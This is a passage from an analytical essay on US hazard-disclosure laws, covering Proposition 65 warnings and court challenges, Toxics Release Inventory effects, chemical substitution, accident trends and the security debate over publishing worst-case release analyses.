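Advice about mercury in fish shows how the third group can grow. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told women who were or might become pregnant to avoid a few high-mercury species while eating other fish. Robinson and colleagues cite a study by Shimshack and Ward, who used shop scanner data and found that at-risk households cut back on all seafood, including the healthy kinds. Shimshack and Ward put the health loss at about $30 per household. If the same households had switched to low-mercury fish, they would have gained about $587.

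The formula works less well for neighbours. A woman who lives beside a refinery can't give up a product she doesn't use, so unless she moves, she falls into one of the groups that carry on as before but worry more. The formula therefore treats her notice as only harmful. Robinson and colleagues designed it for decisions about whether to use a product, and it leaves out other responses, such as evacuating, complaining to the air regulator or suing. It also gives no weight to the idea that the refinery owes her an explanation. Their point about mixing large and small dangers still applies to her, because she has to decide which notices justify going to a public meeting.

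Marlow adds that a warning improves people's health only if they read it, understand it, make a better choice and benefit from that choice. If each step has a 50% chance of success, only about 6% of people benefit, and if each has a 10% chance, only one in 10,000 does. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation covers only people who respond to the warning themselves. In an earlier study, also for the Cato Institute, Marlow quotes a 2004 list of things a typical California hotel had to warn about, including its furniture, locks, candles, crayons and beach sand.

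The law firm Steptoe makes the business case against the law. It says many companies warn only to avoid litigation, and that Californians see so many warnings that the warnings no longer have any effect.

Polsky and Schwarzman reply that consumers were never the main audience. They say the requirement mostly works on firms, which would rather change a product than put a warning on it. Whether firms do this is a separate question from whether the public sees too many warnings. David Roe, Proposition 65's main author, told the Los Angeles Times that he regards every warning as a failure. Michael Barsa, a law professor, conceded to the same newspaper that the warnings don't let anyone weigh risks against benefits, but thought there might be "a sort of crazy genius" to the law as a whole.

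Polsky and Schwarzman also deny that people ignore warnings in general. They quote Edward Weil, a former public enforcer, who says that people give a lot of attention to a warning about lead in children's jewellery but not much to a general sign on the door of an office building. This seems plausible, but it is not very reassuring for non-users, since a sign at the door is one of the main ways the law reaches them.

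### What anyone has measured

Most of the argument about overwarning rests on inference, including the parts that are probably true.

Nobody seems to know how many warnings there are. The Los Angeles Times reported that no public agency checks how many businesses post them. Polsky and Schwarzman say that warnings appear on "a very small fraction" of products, foods and premises, but they rely on what any shopper can see, and they describe their article as intentionally lopsided. The newspaper's examples show that some firms warn without testing, and the incentive to do so suggests that many more do. Neither shows what share of all warnings are needless, so the 80% in the imaginary city is only an assumption.

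In a 1988 survey, Viscusi asked adults in Illinois to imagine a Proposition 65 warning on a product such as breakfast cereal. Robinson and colleagues report that 69% thought it implied the same risk as the 1966 warning on cigarette packets. On a separate scale, 35% placed the risk between that of one and five packs of cigarettes. This is good evidence that the old wording led people to overestimate small risks, at least when they were not used to it.

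However, the survey is evidence that people overreact to warnings, whereas the usual complaint is that they have stopped paying attention. Both could be true if warnings alarm people at first but lose their effect after many repetitions. The survey covered only the initial reaction. On the effect of repetition, Robinson and colleagues say it is "reasonable to speculate" that each new warning makes people less likely to heed earlier ones. In 2003 OEHHA acknowledged that warnings for acrylamide in food might cause "warning fatigue", but this was an official's concern rather than a measurement.

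Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show people a dozen product labels, one with a warning about a serious hazard, and vary how many of the others warned about trivial hazards. If people noticed or acted on the serious warning less often as the trivial warnings increased, that would support the critics. Federal agencies have a similar gap in their evidence. Marlow cites a study of 357 major federal disclosure rules from 2008 to 2013, which found that the agencies had not measured whether people understood the disclosures when they reviewed their rules.

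Marlow looked for an effect on health by comparing cancer rates in the San Francisco area with those in Atlanta, Detroit and Seattle. He allowed 10 to 19 years for the law to make a difference and found little or no sign that it had. But the test was very unlikely to detect an effect. Someone exposed at exactly the warning level for cancer has an added risk of one in 100,000 over 70 years. If the law had spared everyone in San Francisco one such exposure, the yearly rate would have fallen by about 0.014 cases per 100,000 people, from a total of more than 400. Manufacturers that changed their products for California may also have sold the new versions in Atlanta, which would have made any difference between the cities smaller. The result is a fair answer to claims of a large, proven fall in cancer, but it is not evidence of whether there are too many warnings.

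### Changing the words

California has tried to improve the warnings mainly by rewording them. Until 2018, a typical label read that the product "contains a chemical known to the State of California to cause cancer". The text that took effect in August 2018 warns that the product "can expose you to" a named chemical, and adds a warning triangle and a web address. "Can expose you to" is better than "contains" because a chemical sealed inside a product may never reach anyone. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, estimated that the new labelling rules would cost companies $410 million to $818 million over ten years.

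Robinson and colleagues doubt that the change addressed the main problem. The triangle may make people more afraid, and the label still doesn't distinguish large risks from small ones. Few shoppers will have time to research a chemical on a website and weigh its risks against the product's benefits.

The 2018 rules also allowed a short warning on products, with the triangle, the type of harm and the web address but no named chemical. A firm could use it without knowing which chemical it was warning about. Amendments in force since 1 January 2025 require the short warning to name at least one chemical, and give businesses until 2028 to switch. This should discourage some untested warnings, since a firm has to either find out what its product contains or guess. But a firm can still name lead without testing for it, and the amendments added no penalty for needless warnings.

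OEHHA has occasionally removed a warning. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee needed one because roasting the beans produces acrylamide. The FDA objected that the label could mislead people, and in 2019 OEHHA exempted coffee. It did not exempt fried potatoes and biscuits, which contain acrylamide for much the same reason.

### Can a state make a firm say it?

Businesses have had more success in federal court. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so a firm can challenge a law that forces it to give a warning. Courts judge these challenges by one of two tests, each named after a Supreme Court case.

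*Zauderer* is the easier test for the state to meet. It lets the state require commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as long as they are reasonably related to a substantial government interest. If the warning is disputed or misleading, the court applies *Central Hudson* instead, and the state must show that the warning directly advances a substantial interest and restricts the firm's freedom no more than necessary.

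A warning can fail the first test even if every sentence in it is true. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a radiation notice that Berkeley required mobile phone shops to give. The court applied *Zauderer* because each sentence in the notice was accurate. One judge objected that the notice as a whole wrongly implied that carrying a phone was unsafe. The court has since adopted her approach and now considers a warning's overall impression.

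Proposition 65 requires California to list a chemical as "known to the State to cause cancer" even if the evidence comes only from animals, but a shopper who reads the word "known" is likely to assume that the chemical causes cancer in people.

The first successful challenge concerned glyphosate, a weedkiller. California had listed it because the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as a probable human carcinogen. The EPA disagreed, and in 2019 it called any label linking glyphosate to cancer a "false claim". In 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld a permanent ban on enforcing the warning. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *California Prop 65* traces the later rulings to this decision.

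Acrylamide was a harder case because the scientific agencies largely agreed that it was a hazard. It causes cancer in rats and mice at high doses, and the international agency, the EPA and the National Toxicology Program all consider it a probable or likely human carcinogen. Until 2002, nobody knew that it formed in cooked food. Fortin calculates in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* that a single small French fry contains about the daily amount at which California requires a warning.

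The two sides' experts disagreed about what this meant for people who eat chips. The Chamber's epidemiologist reviewed 62 studies of people and found none showing that acrylamide in food raised the risk of cancer. The state's expert replied that such studies are poor at detecting this kind of effect, and that people and rodents process the chemical in similar ways. By then OEHHA had written a more careful warning that quoted the agencies' findings and included an optional statement that many factors affect a person's risk. The state argued that this text was accurate word for word.

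In May 2025 the court rejected the warning. The agencies had found a hazard, but shoppers would read the warning as a claim about their risk from an ordinary diet, and there was no scientific consensus on that risk. The warning therefore failed the *Zauderer* test. It also failed the *Central Hudson* test, because a misleading statement doesn't help the state protect health, and the state could inform people in other ways.

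I find the ruling persuasive about French fries, but it worries me more as a general rule. Cancers can take decades to appear, and if the state has to wait for agreement about human risk at everyday doses, some people will learn of a real danger only after years of exposure. Polsky and Schwarzman complain that industry would ban any label about a risk less certain than gravity. The court didn't go nearly that far, but it made uncertainty a much stronger argument for firms that would rather not warn.

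Two rulings on cosmetics followed. Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a judge in the same district rejected the cancer warning for inhalable airborne particles of titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The other ruling concerned a fourth chemical, diethanolamine, an ingredient in some personal care products. Perkins Coie, another law firm, notes that the attorney general agreed to a permanent ban on that warning instead of going to trial, which suggests that he expected to lose.

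Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026) counted all four as successful challenges in August 2026:

| Chemical | Cancer warnings affected | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate | Weedkiller and other exposures to glyphosate | Permanent ban on enforcement, upheld by the Ninth Circuit in 2023 |
| Acrylamide | Food | Permanent ban since 2 May 2025 |
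| Titanium dioxide | Inhalable particles in cosmetics and personal care products | Permanent ban on new lawsuits since August 2025 |
| Diethanolamine | Cosmetics and personal care products | Permanent ban since 23 June 2026, agreed by the state |

An article in the National Law Review says such rulings have effectively ended private lawsuits over glyphosate, acrylamide and titanium dioxide. Earlier settlements can stay in place, though, as they did when the court first blocked new titanium dioxide suits in 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *In Major Win for Cosmetics Industry*.

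These cases will probably remove some needless warnings about chemicals whose effect on people is in serious doubt, but they do much less about trivial exposures to well-established carcinogens. Scientists agree that benzene causes cancer, so the acrylamide ruling doesn't help a garage owner whose site has a negligible amount of it, and she has the same reasons as before to post a sign.

The courts have also left the state free to issue its own warnings. In the acrylamide ruling, the court proposed that California inform people through its own advertising or online instead of requiring firms to warn them. The "Hot Spots" letter to people who live near a factory already comes close to this, because the air district writes it. The factory still has to pay for delivery, and none of the four cases settled whether it could object to paying.

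## Do hazards fall even when few residents read the notices?

Some hazards probably do fall, because firms can respond to a disclosure law even if their neighbours don't. The evidence is strongest for companies removing chemicals from consumer products, weaker for factory emissions, and weakest for accidents.

### How disclosure can change a firm without informing its neighbours

Suppose a factory buys 60,000 pounds of solvent a year, at $1 a pound, to clean metal parts. Because it has to report its releases to the TRI, its manager works out for the first time where the solvent goes. He finds that 25,000 pounds evaporate from an open tank. A $10,000 lid would prevent half of that loss and pay for itself within a year. The factory would have good reason to fit the lid even if the EPA never published the report.

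Publication adds outside pressure. An investor might see that the factory emits more than its rivals and worry about fines, lawsuits or clean-up costs. A reporter might list the county's biggest polluters, and managers might cut emissions to stay off the list. A furniture chain that buys the parts might ask the factory to clean them with something else. Proposition 65 adds another incentive, because a firm that stops exposing people to a listed chemical no longer has to warn them about it.

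These explanations lead to different predictions. If managers mostly respond to their own figures, firms with and without shareholders should improve about equally. If managers mostly want to avoid posting warnings, they should switch to chemicals that aren't on the list, whether or not those chemicals are safer.

### Investors and reporters

Between 1988 and 1999, the total releases firms reported to the TRI fell by about 40%. Supporters of the programme often credit publicity, and the best evidence that publicity mattered to firms comes from the stock market.

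Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, looked at what happened when the EPA first released the figures in June 1989. He used an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return that the rest of the market would have led investors to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share was expected to rise by 0.5% that day but rose by only 0.3%, its abnormal return is −0.2%. For a company worth $2 billion, that is a shortfall of $4 million.

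Hamilton found that firms that appeared in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the data were published, and the abnormal returns were statistically significant. Publicly held companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of the reported releases, so shareholders had a stake in most of the pollution. Print journalists were more likely to write about a firm's releases if its figures were high.

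The loss was small for a large company, and a one-day fall in share price doesn't show that anyone reduced pollution. But it is good evidence that investors learned something new from the figures, since old news should not move the price. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that investors responded differently to the emissions data in each.

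Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the firms whose share prices fell most on the day emissions data were published later reduced their emissions more than others in the same industry. Comparing firms within an industry helps rule out causes that affect most of its firms, such as a new rule for paper mills.

Even so, the share price may not have caused the reduction. Firms with unexpectedly high emissions probably alarmed investors most, and they may also have had the cheapest opportunities to cut those emissions. Some may just have had a bad year, since a plant that reported a large spill in the first year would look much cleaner in the second even if its managers never looked at the share price. Konar and Cohen say only that their result is consistent with financial markets providing a strong incentive.

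The press could also put pressure on firms. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) combined TRI data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 with the location and content of newspapers. Plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. In Campa's model, firms cut emissions in advance because bad coverage could drive away customers. This makes sense for a firm that sells to consumers, such as a brewery, but a plant that sells industrial chemicals to other factories has less to fear from local readers. Its managers might still care what their neighbours and employees think of them.

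### House prices

Publicity might also lower the price of homes near a polluting plant. Asadoorian found that buyers pay less to live near TRI sites, but they could have been reacting to smoke or lorries rather than to publicity. A better test is whether prices change when the information changes and the plant stays the same.

In 1998, the EPA began requiring several heavily polluting industries to report to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) for the first time. The public saw their figures in 2000. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland used Zillow data on house sales across the country to compare prices near the largest newly reported polluters with prices elsewhere, looking for a sudden change when the news came out. Prices fell after news coverage, but only within half a mile of facilities that reported more than 100 tons of emissions.

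Sanders had already concluded in a working paper that the additional data changed households' beliefs about local pollution. He noted that this contradicted earlier findings that TRI information did not affect what households did.

Distance may explain part of the conflict. A circle with a half-mile radius covers about 0.8 square miles, so it would contain only about 8% of the homes in a 10-square-mile postal district if homes were spread evenly. A 5% fall in the price of those homes would reduce the district's average by 0.4%, which a study of whole districts could easily miss. The newer industries may also have surprised people more than the older ones.

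When house prices fall near a polluting plant, homeowners bear the loss. They then have more reason to complain to the council, and buyers who mind pollution can avoid the area or pay less for a house there. But the fall in prices doesn't hurt the plant unless somebody takes action against it.

### Did releases fall as much as firms reported?

The TRI records only what firms report, so its total can fall faster than the pollution does. One reason is the reporting threshold. A plant might use 12,000 pounds of a solvent one year and release 6,000 pounds of it, then use 9,500 pounds the next year and release 4,750. Its use would then be below the 10,000-pound threshold for chemicals used in this way, so it could stop reporting the solvent. Its releases would have fallen by 21%, but in the TRI they would appear to have fallen by 100%.

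A new estimation method can have a similar effect. Firms may report reasonable estimates instead of measurements, so a plant might multiply the amount of solvent it handles by an assumed leakage rate. If an engineer decides that the true rate is half the old one, that change alone halves the reported releases. The new figure may well be more accurate, but publicity gives firms a much stronger reason to correct estimates that are too high than to look for ones that are too low.

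A firm could also report a false number. In one of two checks on the reports, de Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. The monitors did not always show declines similar to the large drops reported in the TRI.

Reported emissions and monitor readings are likely to differ somewhat even if every plant reports honestly. A monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic and from businesses too small to report, and the wind may carry a plant's emissions away from the monitor. If a factory causes a third of the benzene at a monitor and cuts its benzene emissions by 60%, the reading should fall by only 20%. The comparison is still valuable because the monitors are independent of the firms.

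The second check used the first digits of the numbers. In many large collections of figures that range from very small to very big, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the rarest. Benford's law gives the expected share for each digit *d*:

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30% of the numbers should therefore start with 1, and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton expected the TRI reports for a chemical to follow it if lower first digits were also more common in the monitor readings.

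The reports for lead and nitric acid failed the test, and Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove fraud, because there would also be too many fives if hundreds of plants rounded their estimates to 500 pounds without meaning to deceive anyone. The test also can't show which plants were wrong or whether their figures were too low.

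Self-reported lead emissions data seem to have become more accurate. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied Benford's law to reports from before and after a regulatory change and found evidence of this improvement. More accurate reporting makes trends harder to interpret. If firms underreported in the early years and then became more accurate, the TRI would understate any real reduction.

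### What else could have reduced them?

Even if the whole 40% fall was real, publicity is not the only possible explanation. In 1990, Congress greatly expanded federal control of toxic air pollutants, including many chemicals in the TRI. A refinery that installed new equipment to comply would report lower releases, and its managers might have installed it even if the figures had stayed secret.

Some plants also closed or moved production abroad. The air became cleaner for their old neighbours, but it may not have for people living where production moved. Dividing each plant's releases by its output would help separate cleaner production from lower production, but would not show the reason for the change.

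Total weight can also be a poor guide to harm. A factory that releases 10,000 fewer pounds of a mild irritant and 100 more pounds of a potent carcinogen reduces its total by 9,900 pounds, but its neighbours could be worse off.

The hardest problem is that researchers have no good record of toxic emissions before the TRI. The same law that first required facilities to report their releases also made the figures public, so nobody can compare the trend after 1987 with the trend before it, and releases might already have been falling.

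Petroleum refineries' reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui writes that disclosure is commonly believed to have caused such reductions, and notes that the existing research consisted mainly of stock market studies. Those studies show that investors noticed the figures, but they can't show how much of the decline would have happened without disclosure.

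Publishing the TRI probably caused some reduction, because it cost firms money on the first day and the firms that lost most then cut emissions faster. The reported fall was 40%, but disclosure could account for anywhere from a small part of it to most of it.

### What companies say about Proposition 65

Researchers who study Proposition 65 can ask companies directly why they changed a product. Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman (2025) interviewed business leaders at 32 large manufacturers and retailers for a study in *Environmental Science & Technology*. More than three-quarters said the law had prompted them to reformulate products, and more than 60% said this included products sold outside California, according to The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025).

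About 81% of the companies consulted the state's list when buying raw materials or developing products, according to The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds*. In a statement about the study, Schwarzman said companies had consistently told the researchers that they "would rather eliminate a Prop 65 chemical altogether than post a warning".

The list also gives a company a reason to question its suppliers. Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows* reports that 69% of the companies used the list to request information about ingredients. Several had dropped suppliers that would not remove listed chemicals. If a large retailer does this, the supplier may change what it sells to everybody, which would also benefit shoppers in Ohio who have never heard of the California law.

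In their earlier article, Polsky and Schwarzman describe another way Proposition 65 can protect people who never see a warning. Legislators and regulators use its list of chemicals, and the science behind it, to write ordinary safety rules. They credit the law with helping to bring about restrictions on toxic metals in jewellery, phthalates in plastic toys, and lead in the weights that balance car wheels. Counting warnings, or even firms that reformulated products to avoid one, would miss this benefit.

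The interviews are credible evidence that some large companies changed products because of the law. The people who made these decisions are well placed to explain them. Their accounts also fit the companies' incentives, because a big brand could lose far more from a cancer warning on its packaging than from replacing an ingredient.

However, we can't estimate how often this happens from 32 interviews, where 81% is 26 companies. According to Scientific American, the sample included top-earning brands and leading makers of green cleaning products. Such firms probably have more chemists and more reputation to protect than most. Vermont Soap and Tea Haven, by contrast, added warnings without testing. Firms that care about safety may also have been more willing to give an interview.

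The companies are anonymous, which may have made them more candid but means no one else can check a particular claim. A manager might sincerely credit Proposition 65 for a decision that also followed a European ban or a complaint from a retailer. "We reformulated" could mean a company removed a chemical from its entire range or reduced it slightly in one shampoo.

The interviews are also weaker evidence about hazards to non-users, such as people who live near a factory. They were mostly about products, where a warning can drive away customers, but a factory has no sales to lose among the neighbours it notifies. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024) say in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* that the wish to avoid warnings has also led some businesses to reduce air emissions, but their study does not measure this.

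### What blood and urine samples show

Knox and colleagues tested whether people had less of the listed chemicals in their bodies. They used a federal health survey that takes blood and urine samples from about 5,000 people a year, and analysed its results for 37 chemicals from 1999 to 2016. California had listed 11 of these chemicals before 1999, and it listed another 11 during the study period and four afterwards. The remaining 11 were unlisted but similar to chemicals on the list.

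For the 11 chemicals that California listed during the period, the researchers compared the change among Californians with the change in the rest of the country. Their model, in simplified form, is:

ln(*C*) = *a* + *b*·*L* + *c*·*K* + *d*·(*L* × *K*) + other factors

*C* is the concentration of the chemical in a person's sample. *L* is 1 after California lists the chemical and 0 before, and *K* is 1 for Californians and 0 for everyone else. The number *b* gives the change outside California after the listing, and *d* gives any extra change in California. The other factors include age, sex, ethnicity and income.

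For bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics, *b* was about −0.5 and *d* about 0.1. This means that in California, average levels were about 33% lower after the listing than before, while in the rest of the country they were about 39% lower. The difference between the two declines was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the average change for all 11 chemicals.

We would expect this result if companies reformulated their products for the whole country, as many told the interviewers they did, but also if the law had no effect. The comparison could detect an effect only if it was stronger in California, for example because Californians read the warnings and avoided the products, and it showed no sign of such an effect.

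The survey was also poorly suited to this purpose. It visits only 15 places a year, so a state with about an eighth of the country's population would usually get about two of them. Schwarzman said it "isn't designed to detect changes" caused by state or local policy, according to Environmental Health News' *Stricter toxic chemical rules reduce Californians’ exposures*.

The national declines after listing should also be read with caution. The model compares all the years before a listing with all the years after it, so a chemical that had already been declining steadily for a decade would seem to have fallen because of the listing. Knox and colleagues say this may have happened with toluene and chloroform. It could also partly explain the result for BPA, whose median level fell by only 15% between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, much less than the difference between the full periods before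 and after listing.

Levels fell for six of the 11 chemicals that California listed during the period (55%), and for 11 of the 15 it had not listed by 2016. Six of those 15 were PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals already subject to lawsuits, state laws and voluntary phase-outs. Without PFAS, levels fell for five of the nine remaining unlisted chemicals (56%), almost the same share as for the listed ones.

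The numbers are small and the chemicals differ in many ways, but the results don't suggest that listings generally caused the declines. The survey tends to include chemicals that already worry scientists, so firms and regulators may have been trying to reduce all of them. Proposition 65 could be one of several causes of the general decline, as Knox and colleagues argue, even if these numbers don't show a clear separate effect.

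The best single example is probably DEHP, a phthalate that makes plastic flexible. California listed it as a reproductive hazard in 2003, enforcers brought well-publicised lawsuits, and companies settled by agreeing to remove it from products. DEHP levels in people's bodies then fell. The researchers can trace each step from the listing to the change in products, although California also restricted some uses of DEHP directly.

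The research team has an interest in the law's reputation. Polsky, who used to enforce it, co-wrote both studies. Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* discloses that part of the money for the body-burden study came from Proposition 65 cases, in which litigants directed payments to the institute instead of paying civil penalties. The study still reports plainly that it found no separate effect in California, which is reassuring about how the team handled the data.

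### Similar chemicals take their place

If a firm's main aim is to avoid a warning, a similar chemical that isn't on the list will do. The samples suggest that manufacturers made several such switches:

| Listed chemical | After the listing | Similar chemical | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA (listed 2013) | Median level fell 15% between 2013–14 and 2015–16 | BPS, unlisted | Rose 20% over the same period |
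| DnBP, a phthalate (listed 2005) | Fell | DiBP, unlisted | Rose 240% between 2001–02 and 2015–16 |
| DEHP, a phthalate (listed 2003) | Fell | DiNP, unlisted until 2013 | Rose until 2011–12, then fell 65% between 2013–14 and 2015–16 |

The percentages don't show whether people's total exposure went up or down. A 20% rise from a low level can be a smaller change in the amount of a chemical than a 15% fall from a high level. Whether people were better off also depends on how harmful each chemical is, and substitutes have often been studied less. The evidence for BPS is particularly limited because the survey had measured it in only two rounds.

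DiNP's level fell sharply soon after California listed it too. This suggests that listing can eventually reduce exposure to a substitute, but it took ten years, and people absorbed more of the chemical for most of that time. Proposition 65 covers only the chemicals on its list, so a law that required firms to show that a replacement was safer would deal with the problem more directly.

### Accidents under the risk management program

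An accident-prevention law should be easier to judge, because people generally notice explosions. The EPA's 2026 proposal to change the risk management rules reports that reportable accidents fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023.

The fall is probably too large to be luck. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, a year with an expected count of 147 will usually come within about 12 of that figure, and a year with an expected count of 81 within about nine. The gap of 66 is more than four times what chance would typically produce. Counts for every year would still be better evidence, since choosing two particular years can make an uneven record look like a smooth decline.

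A drop in the number of plants covered could explain some of the change. If the program had covered 10% fewer plants in 2023, accidents per plant would have fallen by 39% instead of 45%. The count also gives the same weight to an accident that injured one worker as to one that forced a town to evacuate. It relies on plants to report their own accidents, and it leaves out near misses and plants outside the program, such as the one in Garden Grove.

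Even a perfect count of accidents would not show what disclosure achieved. The program requires plants to study their hazards, inspect equipment and train workers as well as file a plan. If inspections led operators to replace worn valves, accidents could have fallen without anyone outside the plant reading anything. Plants were also filing plans long before 2014, so the count does not compare periods with and without disclosure. Technology improved over the same years, which the EPA says helped prevent accidents.

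The agency wants to remove duties for which it has no specific data showing that they reduce accidental releases. It estimates that its proposal would save about $235 million to $242 million a year. Many of these duties come from a rule it issued in 2024. The 2014 and 2023 figures can't show whether that rule works, because both predate it. They show that accidents could fall without the rule, but not whether they would have fallen further with it. A lack of data is a fair reason to ask whether a duty is worth its cost, but it isn't evidence that the duty has no effect.

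To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would need to compare plants with the same prevention duties but different amounts of publicity. Comparing plants just above and just below the chemical thresholds would be easier, but it would test the whole program rather than disclosure alone. It would also require accident records from the plants below the thresholds, which don't file risk management plans. Those plants must still report large releases to their state under EPCRA, but 21 states told the EPA that they did not track these reports.

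## Does publishing hazard information help attackers?

Disclosure could prevent some accidents and still do more harm than good if it helped someone cause a release on purpose. Nobody has shown that it helps attackers, but the evidence is too limited to rule out a small effect. Over more than 25 years, the federal government has repeatedly changed its position on how much of a plant's risk management plan (RMP) the public should see.

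### The plan to put worst cases online

The first RMPs were due in June 1999, and the EPA originally planned to publish them in full on the internet, including the offsite consequence analysis with its worst-case distances and population estimates. The FBI and the chemical industry objected, and the EPA agreed to keep that analysis off its website. But anyone could still have requested the analyses under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them online.

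In August 1999, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted access to the offsite consequence analyses but not to the rest of each plan. The act also required the government to assess, before writing permanent rules, whether posting the analyses online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime and whether it would reduce the risk of accidents.

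The Department of Justice (2000) concluded that terrorists might well try to cause an industrial chemical release in the foreseeable future, and that the analyses filed by 15,000 facilities would give them "one-stop shopping" for targets. It considered the internet the most dangerous way to publish the analyses because people could read them anonymously and without being monitored. It had similar concerns about any format that someone could easily convert and post online.

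The department also considered the scale of a possible attack. More than 7,000 worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, almost half the total, had over 1,000 people living within the danger distance. The department accepted that a release would not hurt all of them, but thought that injuring even a small share would make the attack one of the worst in American history. Chernila and Pacenza quote this passage in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (2026), a comment they compiled for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative. The initiative is a network of academics and campaigners that opposes the current restrictions.

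The EPA concluded, in an assessment it still cites, that public disclosure would probably reduce both the number and severity of accidents.

The two assessments pointed in opposite directions, but both could have been right. Publication might prevent several leaks a year and also make an attack slightly more likely. The government would have had to estimate the size of each effect to weigh one against the other.

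### Paper copies in a reading room

The rules that followed in August 2000 were a compromise. Members of the public can read paper copies of the analyses in federal reading rooms, but they cannot photocopy them or take them away. According to EPA, each person can view the analyses for up to ten facilities a year, anywhere in the country. Beyond those ten, a visitor can see the analysis for every facility whose danger zone extends into the planning district where she lives or works.

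Each of these conditions addresses one of the Justice Department's worries. Paper is harder to post online than a file, staff can check who is asking, and the limit makes assembling a national list very slow.

They also make it hard for residents to get the information. EPA acknowledges that even large states have few reading rooms, and that these are generally not close to the communities at risk. A plant can release its own analysis but doesn't have to.

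A resident who only wants to know whether she is in danger can more easily use the EPA's Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, which lets people ask whether an address might be inside a plant's danger zone. The answer tells her whether she has a reason to visit the reading room, but it is of little use to someone who wants to compare thousands of plants.

After the attacks of September 2001, federal agencies removed much more information. The EPA took down the parts of the RMPs it had posted, though the 1999 act had not restricted them. The Department of Transportation closed public access to its national pipeline maps, and the US Geological Survey asked libraries to destroy a disc of water supply data.

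The EPA's restriction lasted for more than two decades. During that time, a resident who wanted to read a plant's accident history had to visit a reading room, file a Freedom of Information Act request, or find a state or local official who had access. In 2022 the agency acknowledged that it was limiting access to the whole RMP database although the law restricted only the offsite consequence analyses.

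### What a list adds to its entries

Most people who make the security argument accept that many individual facts about a plant are public. They worry about what happens when somebody combines them.

Suppose it takes four hours to work out one plant's chemicals, quantities and surroundings from scattered records. An attacker comparing 15,000 plants would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work, but could rank them all in minutes with a searchable database. A resident would save much less time because she only needs to know about the plants near her home. The Justice Department could therefore object to a database even if it contained no secrets.

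Critics reply that the information is already available. Refineries are easy to see, and the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) has published the names, locations and chemicals of thousands of plants for decades. In 2026 EPA cited the TRI as proof that the government can make such information easy to find without increasing security risks. This is a good answer to objections to naming plants and chemicals, but the TRI doesn't include worst-case distances, so it can't show that publishing those would be safe.

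Critics could also point out that an attacker doesn't need to find the most dangerous of 15,000 sites. The ranking wouldn't help an attacker who would settle for a large plant he already knew about. How much a database helps therefore depends on how attackers choose their targets, and the dispute has produced very little evidence about that.

Secrecy also leaves the hazard in place. Suppose a bleach factory's neighbours learned that it kept chlorine cylinders and persuaded it to make bleach without storing chlorine. Neither an accident nor sabotage could then release the gas from a cylinder. Hiding the cylinders instead would make the factory no safer from accidents, and safer from attack only if the attacker had no other way to find out about them.

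Chernila and Pacenza accuse the EPA of inconsistency. In February 2026 the agency proposed to limit public information on security grounds, and also to stop requiring many existing refineries and chemical plants to consider safer technology. They argue that if an attack would be terrible enough to justify secrecy, it would also be terrible enough to justify stronger safeguards.

The two proposals are hard to reconcile, though cost explains part of the difference. EPA estimates that firms would save about $169 million a year if they no longer had to implement safer technology, while restricting information costs them almost nothing. EPA also says that a study of the same process could recommend different changes depending on whether the main concern was sabotage, equipment failure or a flood. That is a reason to take care with such studies, but it doesn't justify replacing them with secrecy.

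### Common accidents and rare attacks

Opponents of secrecy also stress that accidents are far more common than attacks. A tracker run by the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, a campaign group, recorded 213 dangerous chemical incidents in the United States in 2025, according to Chernila and Pacenza. It recorded another 105 between January and early May 2026. Of these, 31 caused injuries, seven caused deaths and 24 led to evacuations.

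Only 66 of the 213 incidents the tracker recorded in 2025 were at facilities with a risk management plan (RMP), so even with complete access to the plans, neighbours would have learned nothing about most of the sites. The tracker and the EPA count different things, so those 66 incidents can't be compared directly with the 81 reportable accidents the EPA counted in 2023.

Accidents are clearly more common, but an attack could do far more harm than a typical accident. Publication reduces harm overall if

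accidents prevented × harm per accident > attacks added × harm per attack

Suppose publication prevented 1% of 81 accidents a year and caused one extra attack per century. It would then prevent 81 accidents for each attack it caused, so an attack would have to do 81 times as much harm as an average accident to cancel the benefit. If an average accident injured two people, the attack would have to injure 162. The Justice Department was worried about attacks larger than that, so someone who accepted these invented figures might still oppose publication. If publication prevented 10% of accidents, the attack would have to injure 1,620 people.

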